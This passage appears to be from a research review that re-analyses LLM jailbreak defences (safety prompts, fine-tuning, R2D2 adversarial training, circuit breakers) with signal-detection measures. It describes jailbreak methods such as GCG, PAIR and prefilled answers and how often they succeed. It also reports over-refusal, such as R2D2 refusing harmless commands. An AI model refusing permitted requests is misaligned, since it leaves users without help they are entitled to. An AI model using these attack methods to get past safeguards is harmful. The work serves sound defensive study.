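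In Zheng and colleagues' plots, a straight line separated most harmful questions from harmless ones even without a safety prompt. Adding safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses, and did not noticeably widen the gap between them. Zheng and colleagues judged the gap from the plots, so they could have missed a small improvement.

Where the models' answers allow a test, they support the second explanation, that safety prompts make models refuse more. Averaged over the eight models, Llama-2's official safety prompt cut compliance with harmful questions from 37% to 5% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 8%. Vicuna's compliance with harmful questions fell from 21% to 5% while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 1% to 8%, so its discrimination ($d'$) stayed at about 3.1. CodeLlama's $d'$ also hardly changed, from 3.3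 to 3.2. Llama-2 refused every harmful question even without the prompt, so the only visible effect was a rise in refusals of harmless ones, from 4% to 21%.

The other five models refused no harmless questions without a safety prompt, so their starting $d'$ is unknown. With the log-linear correction, their $d'$ increases by 0.2 to 1.6. These gains may be real, or the correction may have understated the starting values.

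A safety prompt can reduce both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones if its developer optimises it to do so. Zheng and colleagues replaced the words of the prompt with numerical inputs, which they trained to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Compared with the official prompt, the trained version cut average compliance on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, from 10.3% to 1.4%, and refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. A lower threshold for refusal cannot produce both changes. However, the new harmless questions had the same "How to" form as the training data, and none resembled a harmful request very closely.

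They also tested the trained prompt against an attack that appends an optimised string of characters. Compliance was 54.1% with no safety prompt, 13.3% with the official one and 3.1% with the trained one. But the models had complied with 49.4% of the same requests when asked plainly, so the attack added less than five percentage points. The strings came from an attack on Llama-2, and most of the models tested were different. The test therefore shows little about how well the trained prompt would resist an effective jailbreak.

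### Eight kinds of system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested a much wider range of instructions. Their 72 system prompts covered eight priorities at three levels of clarity, with three wordings for each combination. The priorities included answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification and relying on evidence. Vague prompts only named the priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding." Explicit prompts also stated when to apply it, and the clearest prompts added what to do in uncertain cases. Ten open models answered the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt, and three commercial models answered a small sample.

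The table gives partial eta squared, which measures how much a factor matters. It is the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

| Factor | Effect on $c$ | Effect on $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Type of system prompt | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.188 | 0.014 |

Discriminability ($d'$) depended mostly on the model. The type of prompt had a larger effect on the criterion ($c$) than on discriminability. All 13 models were readier to refuse under refusal prompts, where $c$ averaged 0.30, than under prompts to answer directly, where it averaged 0.55. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, switching from direct-answer prompts to refusal prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models readier to refuse, lowering $c$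 from 0.51 to 0.36 with no significant change in $d'$.

These figures somewhat overstate the contrast between the two measures. An error in one refusal rate changes $d'$ twice as much as $c$, so $d'$ has more unexplained variation and a smaller partial eta squared for an effect of the same size. The average $d'$ was 2.46 under prompts telling models to answer directly and 2.25 under prompts telling them to rely on evidence, a gap nearly as large as the 0.25 gap in $c$. However, the effects on $c$ were more consistent across models, while those on $d'$ varied in direction. The analysis also has no term for prompts that help one model and hurt another, so any such effects count as unexplained variation. A developer could still find a prompt that improves discriminability for a particular model.

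The results held in two checks. Among the ten open models alone, prompt type had an effect of 0.360 on $c$ and 0.063 on $d'$. On 28 requests that all 13 models had answered, the effects were 0.215 and 0.060.

Gupta and Tanwisuth applied no jailbreaks, so their results cover only plain requests. They tested each commercial model on only 28 to 30 requests, too few to conclude much about any one of them. The judge was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that saw only the response. It agreed with a human rater on 68.6% of 105 responses but did better on refusals, matching 18 of the 21 the rater identified.

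### Twenty-eight defences on two models

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, compared safety prompts directly with fine-tuning and other methods. They tested 13 single defences and 15 combinations on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images as well as text. The single defences fall into four groups:

- System reminders add a safety prompt. One told the model to examine the image and request for danger, one set out a detailed policy, and one gave six worked examples, half of them refusals.
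- Model optimisation covers fine-tuning on preferred answers (SFT), training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and SafeDecoding, which uses a fine-tuned copy to guide the model's choice of words.
- Query rewriting has the model first describe the image or state the intention of the request, and then answer using that text.
- Noise injection alters the input at random, for example by masking part of the image or swapping words.

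To see how each defence worked, Long and colleagues asked the 13B model whether it would comply with a request or refuse it, and read off the probability it gave to refusing. They asked twice, with the labels for the two options swapped, and averaged the results. Let $p(x)$ be this probability for a request $x$ without a defence and $p_\delta(x)$ the probability with defence $\delta$. The mean shift, calculated separately for harmful and benign requests, is

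$$\text{mean shift} = \mathbb{E}[p_\delta(x)] - \mathbb{E}[p(x)].$$

The distance change compares the whole distributions of refusal probabilities, $P$:

$$\text{distance change} = \text{Dist}\big(P^{\delta}_{\text{benign}}, P^{\delta}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \text{Dist}\big(P_{\text{benign}}, P_{\text{harmful}}\big).$$

Here Dist can be any measure of how different two distributions are, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

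A change of threshold alone can shift mean refusal rates unequally, so unequal shifts do not show better discrimination. For example, only the threshold changes between Model A and Model B, yet refusals rise by 24 percentage points for harmless requests and by only 6 for plain harmful ones. The distance change is a better guide because a pure change of threshold stretches or squeezes the refusal probabilities without altering their order, which in theory leaves the Jensen-Shannon divergence unchanged. An estimate from a few hundred requests may still change if many probabilities cluster near 0 or 1.

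Long and colleagues found that system reminders and model optimisation raised refusal probabilities for both harmful and benign requests, without necessarily widening the gap between them. They call this a "safety shift". Query rewriting widened the gap, either by raising the probabilities for harmful requests or by lowering them for benign ones, an effect they call "harmfulness discrimination". Noise injection changed little. They report the same broad pattern on three other models that accept images and on the text-only Llama-3.1-8B.

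What a model says it would do may differ from what it does. The models refused somewhat more often when asked to choose whether to comply than when responding to the request itself, and the defences widened this gap. Across defences, refusal rates for harmful requests in the two settings had a rank correlation of only 0.59. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their probe as a measure of the model's actual refusal probability.

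### Calculating $d'$ from their results

Long and colleagues also had the models answer the requests normally and counted refusals by matching phrases. One of their benchmarks, MOSSBench, is useful here because its harmless requests look risky. They used 196 harmful and 240 harmless requests from it. The refusal rates below are from the paper, and the values of $d'$ and $c$ are new calculations from those rates. Each pair gives the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless ones.

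| Defence | 7B refusals | 7B $d'$ | 7B $c$ | 13B refusals | 13B $d'$ | 13B $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% / 3% | 0.80 | 1.48 | 30% / 4% | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Reminder to check for danger | 32% / 4% | 1.28 | 1.11 | 47% / 8% | 1.33 | 0.74 |
| Safety policy | 18% / 2% | 1.14 | 1.48 | 34% / 3% | 1.47 | 1.15 |
| Worked examples | 37% / 5% | 1.31 | 0.99 | 52% / 8% | 1.46 | 0.68 |
| SFT | 50% / 12% | 1.18 | 0.59 | 49% / 12% | 1.15 | 0.60 |
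| SafeDecoding | 31% / 6% | 1.06 | 1.03 | 42% / 7% | 1.27 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 28% / 3% | 1.30 | 1.23 | 39% / 5% | 1.37 | 0.96 |
| Image description | 21% / 2% | 1.25 | 1.43 | 27% / 6% | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Description, image removed | 34% / 6% | 1.14 | 0.98 | 45% / 11% | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| Stated intention | 20% / 1% | 1.48 | 1.58 | 26% / 3% | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Image upside down (noise) | 10% / 2% | 0.77 | 1.67 | 34% / 3% | 1.47 | 1.15 |

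On the 13B model, SFT seems to have changed almost nothing but the refusal threshold. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 30% to 49%, but $d'$ fell slightly and $c$ dropped by about half. On the 7B model, SFT lowered $c$ further but also raised $d'$ from 0.80 to 1.18, so it may have improved discrimination there. Both models had a higher $d'$ with worked examples than with SFT, and refused fewer harmless requests.

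Most differences in $d'$ are too small to trust. Rounding in the published rates can change a value by a few hundredths, or by nearly 0.1 where a model refused only 1% of harmless requests, but sampling error matters more. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the difference between a defended and an undefended model has a 95% margin of roughly 0.45 on the 13B model, which is larger than every change in the table. The true margin is probably a little smaller, because each defence faced the same requests. Turning the image upside down, which has no obvious connection to recognising harm, gave the same $d'$ as the safety policy. The fall in $c$ under SFT, by contrast, is well outside its margin of about 0.2.

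The gains on the 7B model are larger, mostly 0.3 to 0.7, and about the size of their margins. They are all measured against the same undefended result, so if that result were low by chance, every defence would look better than it is. The four kinds of noise had values of 0.62 to 0.88, close to the undefended 0.80, which suggests that the baseline was not low by chance.

Query rewriting did not meaningfully improve discrimination on the 13B model, despite its "discrimination" label. Its three versions had a $d'$ of 0.94 to 1.24, compared with 1.23 for the undefended model, and all three reminders scored higher. On the 7B model, two of the three versions of rewriting scored about the same as the reminders, and stating the intention scored highest. The labels came from the probe and a different benchmark, so they may not describe how models answer MOSSBench requests.

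Phrase matching could also favour some defences. The reminder to check for danger instructs the model to answer "I am sorry", one of the phrases counted as a refusal, so the judge would detect refusals more reliably under that reminder than under the others.

### Combinations and training data

Combining a reminder with SFT or SafeDecoding produced some of the highest refusal rates. On the 13B model, the four combinations refused 62% to 74% of MOSSBench's harmful requests, but also 21% to 38% of its harmless ones. Their $d'$ was 0.95 to 1.14, lower than the undefended model's. Combinations that used only reminders had a higher $d'$, from 1.24 to 1.50.

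Long and colleagues recommend combining query rewriting with a reminder or model optimisation to balance safety and helpfulness. On MOSSBench, those combinations were no better than single defences, with a $d'$ of 0.92 to 1.26 on the 13B model and 0.48 to 1.10 on the 7B model. The paper's summary score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the response rate on harmless ones. This ranks defences in the same order as subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones, so it mixes discriminability with the threshold.

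On the second benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, combining worked examples with SFT improved the 13B model's discrimination. Without defenses, the model refused 10% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, for a $d'$ of 0.60. With both defenses, it refused 56% and 8%, which raised $d'$ to 1.56. On MOSSBench, by contrast, the same combination lowered $d'$ from 1.23 to 0.96.

The choice of requests probably explains the disagreement. MM-SafetyBench removes the harmful words from the text and prints them at the bottom of an image. Long and colleagues took their harmless requests from another source, so those images may not contain printed words in the same place, and the requests were not chosen to look risky. A defence could score well on their test by reacting to printed words in an image, or by refusing anything that looks slightly suspicious. It would score much worse on MOSSBench, where the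 harmless requests also look suspicious.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the content of the training examples. Long and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on VLGuard, a dataset that emphasises refusals. The model then refused 90% of MOSSBench's harmful requests and 79% of its harmless ones, and its $d'$ fell from 0.80 to 0.48. Adding 5,000 general examples to the training data lowered the two rates to 76% and 42% and raised $d'$ to 0.91. With SPA-VL, a dataset whose responses discuss safety instead of mostly refusing, adding the same number of general examples raised $d'$ from 0.97 to 1.18. In both cases, the general examples made the model refuse less and may have helped it discriminate better.

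### Defences that react to position and trigger words

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to recognise features that happen to accompany attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such shortcuts in defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page. The paper tests two fine-tuning methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama-3 and Mistral, along with five separate filters. All the test inputs were harmless.

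In the first test, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions. For questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, the table shows how often the defended models failed to answer each of the two.

| Model and defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

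Li and colleagues call these failures refusals, but they counted every response from which they could not extract an answer as one. With Llama-3, ignoring the second question may be what the developers intended, because the prompt put that question in a separate input field and StruQ trains models to prioritize instructions over the contents of data fields. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the same instruction, so its results are better evidence of a shortcut. In a follow-up with five questions per prompt, undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

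The second test used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words that often appear in attacks. Two of the filters, ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard, flagged 53.9% and 58.5% of them. Both had flagged under 14% of ordinary harmless prompts, but those were different prompts, so the words may not explain the whole gap. In a fairer test, which removed the words from the same 113 prompts, ProtectAIv2's rate fell by 30 points to 23.8%, while LakeraGuard's fell by only 11, to 47.7%. The trigger words clearly mattered for ProtectAIv2, but LakeraGuard flagged many of these prompts for some other reason. The fine-tuned models flagged fewer of the prompts, at most 15.9%, and Mistral with SecAlign flagged none.

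The evidence that defences fail on unfamiliar topics is weaker. Li and colleagues report that Mistral's average accuracy on three exam benchmarks fell from 23.3% to about 12% with StruQ and about 10% with SecAlign. This drop need not involve refusals. The two lower figures also match the averages from the test with two questions per prompt, so position may account for much of the loss.

Wrapped benign prompts would expose shortcuts like these, and would also help to explain the MM-SafetyBench results.

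### From plain requests to attacked ones

On plain requests, general safety prompts and refusal-heavy fine-tuning mostly shift the model's threshold for refusing. Self-Reminder and RPO, two defences that add text to the prompt, also increased refusals of harmless requests in most of the tests on diffusion models. The evidence for better discrimination is strongest for Zheng and colleagues' trained prompt, which reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Worked examples are promising, but the gain on the 13B model could be due to chance. The evidence for query rewriting comes mainly from models' statements about what they would do.

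Long and colleagues also tested ten of their single defences on JailbreakV-28K, a collection of jailbreaks for models that accept images. The table compares behaviour under attack with behaviour on plain requests, using rank correlations between the share of attacked requests refused and two measures from MOSSBench. The correlations are calculated over the ten defences and the undefended model.

| Measure on plain requests | 7B | 13B |
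|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| $d'$ | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Defences that refused more harmless requests also tended to stop more attacks, as the threshold model predicts. A higher $d'$ on plain requests did not predict better resistance. SFT, for instance, had one of the lower $d'$ values on the 13B model but stopped 62% of attacks, the most of any single defence, compared with 40% for the undefended model.

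With only 11 points per model, these correlations are rough. Most of the differences in $d'$ were within sampling error, and noise weakens any correlation, so the near-zero values for $d'$ do not show that discriminability is useless under attack. The data may also contain a mistake, because nearly all the published results for individual attacks are identical on the 7B and 13B models for the three methods that involve training. Without those methods, the 13B correlations are 0.70 and 0.25.

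Even a general increase in refusals protected the models better against some attacks than others. On the 13B model, the reminder to check for danger raised refusals of template jailbreaks from 52% to 65%, but lowered refusals from 5% to zero when the request was typed into an image. JailbreakV-28K contains no harmless requests, so these results can't be used to calculate $d'$ under attack.

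## Adversarial training and circuit breakers re-examined

Two defences from 2024, R2D2 and circuit breakers, came with bolder claims than the safety prompts and fine-tuning methods in the previous section. R2D2 trains a model against an attack that keeps adapting to it. Circuit breakers disrupt a model's internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful. Their developers reported much lower ASRs with little loss of usefulness. Other researchers found that both defences made models refuse many more harmless requests of certain kinds, so extra refusals may explain part of the drop in ASR.

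### How R2D2 trains against attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it trains and teaching it to resist. With language models, the attack is the slow part. GCG, an optimiser that appends a string of characters to a request, takes about 20 minutes per request on a model with 7 billion parameters. Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), reduces this time by keeping a pool of 180 requests and their attack strings throughout training. At each of 500 steps, it draws eight requests from the pool, improves their strings with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and updates the model. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied.

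Each update minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(1 - f(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log f(r \mid x) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}}.$$

Here $x$ is an attacked request, $t$ is the harmful opening the attack aims for, $r$ is a fixed refusal sentence, and $f$ is the probability the model gives to a text. The first term lowers the probability of the harmful opening, and the second raises the probability of the refusal. The third is ordinary training on harmless conversations. Without it, the model could minimise the other two by refusing every prompt, so over-refusal is a built-in risk of the method.

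### R2D2's original results

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr-7B, a chat model that other developers built from the same base without safety training. The table gives the share of 200 short harmful requests that each model answered.

| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| Optimised string (GCG) | 90.5% | 0.0% |
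| Evolved templates (AutoDAN) | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| Human-written templates | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| Model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| Model explores a tree of rewrites (TAP) | 83.0% | 76.5% |

Over all attacks and request types, R2D2 had an average ASR of 19.1%, the third lowest of the models tested, compared with 62.7% for Zephyr.

The average obscures large differences between attacks. R2D2 nearly eliminated compliance with plain requests and with GCG, the attack it trained on, but its ASR under TAP was only 6.5 points below Zephyr's, a gap within sampling error for 200 requests. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, and suggest training on several kinds of attack at once.

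Another part of the benchmark has 100 harmful requests that come with a passage of background text. R2D2 answered 48% of these when asked plainly and 21% with a GCG string attached, so the attack made it refuse more. On Zephyr, the string raised compliance slightly, from 86% to 90%. During R2D2's training, the optimised strings appeared only with harmful requests, so the model may have learned to refuse the string itself. If so, its excellent GCG results are weak evidence of its ability to recognise harm.

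### Usefulness tests without the chat template

The original evidence that R2D2 stayed useful was its score on MT-Bench, which grades conversational answers out of 10. R2D2 scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 7.34 for Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues note that Zephyr is not an exact counterpart because it had an extra stage of training. They conclude that adversarial training can greatly improve robustness "while preserving general performance".

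Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues re-examined R2D2 in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), while developing a rival method. They point out that researchers commonly run safety tests with the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns in normal use. But standard usefulness tests such as MMLU leave the template out, so the model receives the question as plain text to continue. A model that refuses heavily in conversation can therefore still score well on these usefulness tests. Some of them can't detect a refusal at all, because they only compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers.

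MMLU scores measured without the chat template can be misleading because they can miss refusals. R2D2 scored 61.7% without the template, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions (5.4%), while Zephyr refused none.

The template doesn't explain the MT-Bench score, because MT-Bench uses a template. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute the score to the phrasing of the questions. Datasets of harmful requests are mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and R2D2 seems to have learned to refuse commands. When they talked to the model, it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?"

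### Harmless requests phrased as commands

To measure the problem, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote HARMLESS, a set of 40 harmless requests with the same grammar as the harmful ones. The requests include a chocolate cake recipe, the rules of soccer and a story about a lost puppy. They used the chat template and checked the answers by hand. Zephyr answered all 40, while R2D2 answered 17 and refused 23 (57.5%). With so few requests, the 95% interval is wide, about 42% to 71%, but even the lower end is a very high refusal rate for requests like these.

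R2D2's benign refusal rate thus ranges from 5.4% on exam questions to 57.5% on commands. In a third test, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that R2D2 refused 10.6% of 500 ordinary requests from WildChat.

Polite phrasing also makes models more likely to answer harmful requests, though less than the conversations suggest. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked politely, R2D2 gave instructions for building a bomb. But when they rephrased a set of harmful requests in the same way, R2D2 answered only 12.5%, compared with 52.5% for Zephyr, so its refusals evidently depend on more than whether a request is phrased as a command. The true rates are probably somewhat higher for at least some models, because the judge marked several harmful answers as safe.

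The random-refusal check from the section on matching roughly measures how well R2D2 targets its refusals. Zephyr's ASR under PAIR was 87.5%. If Zephyr had refused 57.5% of all requests at random, its ASR would have fallen to 37%. R2D2's ASR was higher, at 60% according to the paper's results table or 40% according to its text, so its extra refusals did no better against this attack than random ones would have. The check is harsh on R2D2 because the 57.5% refusal rate was measured on commands, and PAIR's rewrites need not be commands. But this is also a practical weakness, since many of R2D2's refusals depend on a style of request that an attacker can easily avoid.

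R2D2 stopped every GCG attack in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests too, which random refusals could not do, so the training did have an effect. But it is not true that R2D2 preserved general performance while resisting a wide range of attacks.

### Continuous adversarial training

A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. Xhonneux and colleagues' continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks the model by adding a small change to each embedding instead of searching for words. It adjusts these changes over ten steps to make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model with the same three kinds of term as R2D2. A variant, CAPO, replaces the harmless conversations with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation as either method.

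The table shows their results beside the two benign refusal tests. Each ASR comes from the same 40 harmful requests. (The paper's results table labels the trained Zephyr as CAPO, but its text and training settings indicate CAT.)

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | HARMLESS refused | MMLU refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 0% | 0 |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 57.5% | 308 |
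| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 1% | 217 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 20 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 35% | 20 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 2 |
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% | 5 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0 |

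Xhonneux and colleagues say that their models refuse substantially less than R2D2. The trained Zephyr clearly does on HARMLESS, but it also refused 217 MMLU questions, only about 30% fewer than R2D2, so its large gain against PAIR came with some over-refusal. Phi-3-Mini did worse with CAT. It refused 14 of the 40 harmless requests, up from one, and PAIR succeeded exactly as often as before.

Gemma with CAPO gives the clearest evidence of a gain that extra refusal does not explain. Its ASR fell under all three attacks, most under GCG, and it refused nothing in either benign test. Training with the same loss but no attacks barely changed the GCG result, so the attacks during training seem to matter. Gemma with CAPO did lose some quality, with its MT-Bench score falling from 5.76 to 4.58. However, neither benign test includes harmless requests that look harmful, so the tests could not detect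 a rise in refusals of such requests.

### How circuit breakers work

R2D2 and CAT train a model to refuse when attacked. Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker who gets past the refusal can then use all of the model's abilities. Their method is meant to stop the model from producing a harmful answer even after it has begun one.

The training data has two parts. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which the team generated with a model that has no safeguards. The retain set contains material the model should handle as before, including ordinary conversations and the over-refusal prompts of XSTest. For a model that already refuses well, some circuit breaker examples contain only the harmful answer, because the request would trigger a refusal and the harmful internal activity would never appear.

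During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model being trained. Let $h_0$ be the frozen copy's internal activations at a given layer and $h$ those of the trained model. On harmful text the training minimises

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{h \cdot h_0}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h_0 \rVert}\right),$$

which is the cosine similarity between the two, cut off at zero. It reaches zero when the trained model's activations are at right angles to the original ones. On the retain set the training minimises the distance $\lVert h - h_0 \rVert$, which keeps the activations where they were. The weight shifts from the first goal towards the second as training proceeds. The whole process took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on a single processor.

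A model trained with circuit breakers may begin a harmful answer and then lapse into nonsense, because training has changed the activations it needs to continue. Counting stock refusal phrases would miss such responses, so Zou and colleagues also flagged improbable text when they measured these models' refusals.

### The original figures for circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Average compliance with harmful requests, across nine attacks and a run with no attack, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1, and average scores on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests fell by at most 0.5 points.

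Unlike the R2D2 paper, this one also measured refusals of harmless requests, by counting how many of 500 non-toxic WildChat requests each model refused.

| Model | WildChat refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.0% |
| Mistral with circuit breakers | 3.4% |
| Llama-3 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3 with circuit breakers | 6.2% |
| R2D2 | 10.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.6% |

Mistral's increase of seven requests could be due to chance. Llama-3's increase of 20, from 11 to 31, probably isn't. The paper reports both increases and notes that the rates remain well below those of R2D2 and Claude 3 Opus. Its abstract nevertheless says that circuit breakers prevent harmful outputs "without sacrificing utility".

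Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods, has the most striking robustness results in the paper. It answered none of the harmful requests in nine of the ten conditions. But the table of WildChat refusals omits Cygnet, so readers can't tell how much of this robustness comes from a general tendency to refuse.

### The Confirm Labs test and the replies to it

Confirm Labs tested the released models within weeks and posted the results on LessWrong as *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024). Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look harmful, but only from 5.5% to 9% on a sample of WildChat.

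The WildChat result broadly agrees with the original paper, so the dispute is about which harmless requests matter. WildChat contains few borderline requests, so an increase in refusals that is obvious on OR-Bench is barely visible on WildChat. The original claim that circuit breakers cause few extra refusals is roughly right for ordinary users, but wrong for people who often ask about poisons, weapons or fraud for good reasons.

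One reply on LessWrong was that refusing prompts with suspicious wording may be acceptable. For some products it is, and some OR-Bench prompts may deserve a refusal. But even if the trade-off is acceptable, that does not show that the model is any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Confirm Labs had also broken the defended model, most easily with a method that uses the model's internal activations to guide the search for a prompt. The reply to this was that a defence still has value if it makes attackers work harder. That is a fair point about absolute robustness, especially for models that a company hosts itself, since outsiders cannot read their activations. Like the first reply, it leaves open whether attackers have to work harder because the model recognises harm better or because it refuses more.

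### How much could extra refusal explain?

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what the ASR would be if circuit breakers only lowered the threshold. In the threshold model, lowering the threshold moves every refusal rate by the same distance on the $z$ scale, provided that the groups of requests have equal spreads. The refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 4% to 38.5%, which is a move of 1.46. Subtracting 1.46 from the undefended model's $z(\text{ASR})$ gives the estimate on the $z$ scale. For GCG on Llama-3, $z(44.5\%)$ is −0.14, and subtracting 1.46 gives −1.60, which corresponds to an ASR of about 5.5%.

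The table shows these predictions beside the results Zou and colleagues report. "Before" is the undefended model, "predicted" is the effect of a lower threshold alone, and "actual" is the model with circuit breakers.

| Attack | Mistral before | Predicted | Actual | Llama-3 before | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 10% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Human-written templates | 77.4% | 24% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
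| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 52% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| TAP rewrites made for other models | 85.8% | 35% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 17% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 3% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 40% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0% | 57% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 34% | 3.3% |
| Altered embeddings | 92.1% | 48% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 27% | 9.6% |
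| Altered activations | 73.7% | 20% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 46% | 8.7% |

Under PAIR and translation, both models did worse than predicted, so a general increase in refusals of this size would have been enough to produce those gains. The same is true of plain requests and the TAP rewrites on Llama-3. In the last three rows, however, the actual rates are far below the predictions on both models.

Prefilled answers are the most informative case. The attacker writes the first words of the model's reply so that the model seems to have already agreed. Making the model more likely to refuse should help little, because the attack skips the point at which it would normally refuse. Circuit breakers can still act while the model writes the rest of the reply, as Zou and colleagues designed them to do.

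The calculation applies one shift to both models, although their refusal rates probably rose by different amounts. Unequal spreads would also change the predictions. The choice of benign prompts matters even more. The WildChat rates from the original paper give a threshold shift of only 0.48 for Llama-3. With that shift, the predicted ASR would be 27% for GCG, far above the actual 2.5%, and 9% for PAIR, still close to the actual 7.5%.

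The same choice affects $d'$ on plain requests. With the WildChat rates, circuit breakers raise it from 1.9 to 3.5 on Mistral and from 3.2 to 3.8 on Llama-3. With the OR-Bench rates, it rises only from 1.6 to 1.9 on Mistral and falls from 2.9 to 2.5 on Llama-3. Circuit breakers clearly improved the separation between harmful requests and everyday ones, but these figures give little evidence that they improved the separation between harmful requests and those that merely look harmful.

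### Comparisons with safety prompts and probes

Two further comparisons in the original paper help distinguish the effect of circuit breakers from a general increase in refusals. One is with a safety prompt, which mainly lowers a model's threshold for refusing, as the previous section described. Zou and colleagues gave a version of Llama-3 access to software tools and asked it to carry out 100 harmful tasks. In the forced condition, the attacker made the model begin its reply with the name of a tool.

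| Defence | Harmful tasks, plain | Harmful tasks, forced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 82% |
| Safety prompt | 29% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 8% | 14% |

The safety prompt halved compliance with plain requests but did almost nothing once the attacker forced the opening of the reply, while circuit breakers worked in both conditions. A model that reads images showed the same pattern. A safety prompt cut its compliance with plain requests from 77.4% to 12.0%, but its compliance with attacked images was 96.2%, slightly higher than without the prompt. With circuit breakers, the rates were 2.3% and 14.3%. The paper gives no benign refusal rates for these experiments, so the defences may have differed in how often they refused harmless tasks. Still, the results suggest that circuit breakers do something a safety prompt does not.

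The other comparison is nearly matched. Zou and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations as it writes and stop it when they detect harm. They trained the probes on the same data as the circuit breakers and set the thresholds so that both had about the same refusal rate on WildChat.

| Defence | Mistral, WildChat refused | Mistral, average ASR | Llama-3, WildChat refused | Llama-3, average ASR |
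|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 3.6% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Larger probe | 3.6% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.4% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |

At equal refusal rates on ordinary requests, circuit breakers had the lowest ASR on both models, averaged across plain requests and four attacks. The attacks did not try to evade the probes, which should have improved the probes' results, so the advantage of circuit breakers over them may be larger than it looks. But the probes and circuit breakers were trained on the same data, so any gaps in its coverage of harmless requests that look harmful might affect both. The table also omits the undefended model at the same refusal rate, which is needed to show how much of the overall gain comes from refusing more.

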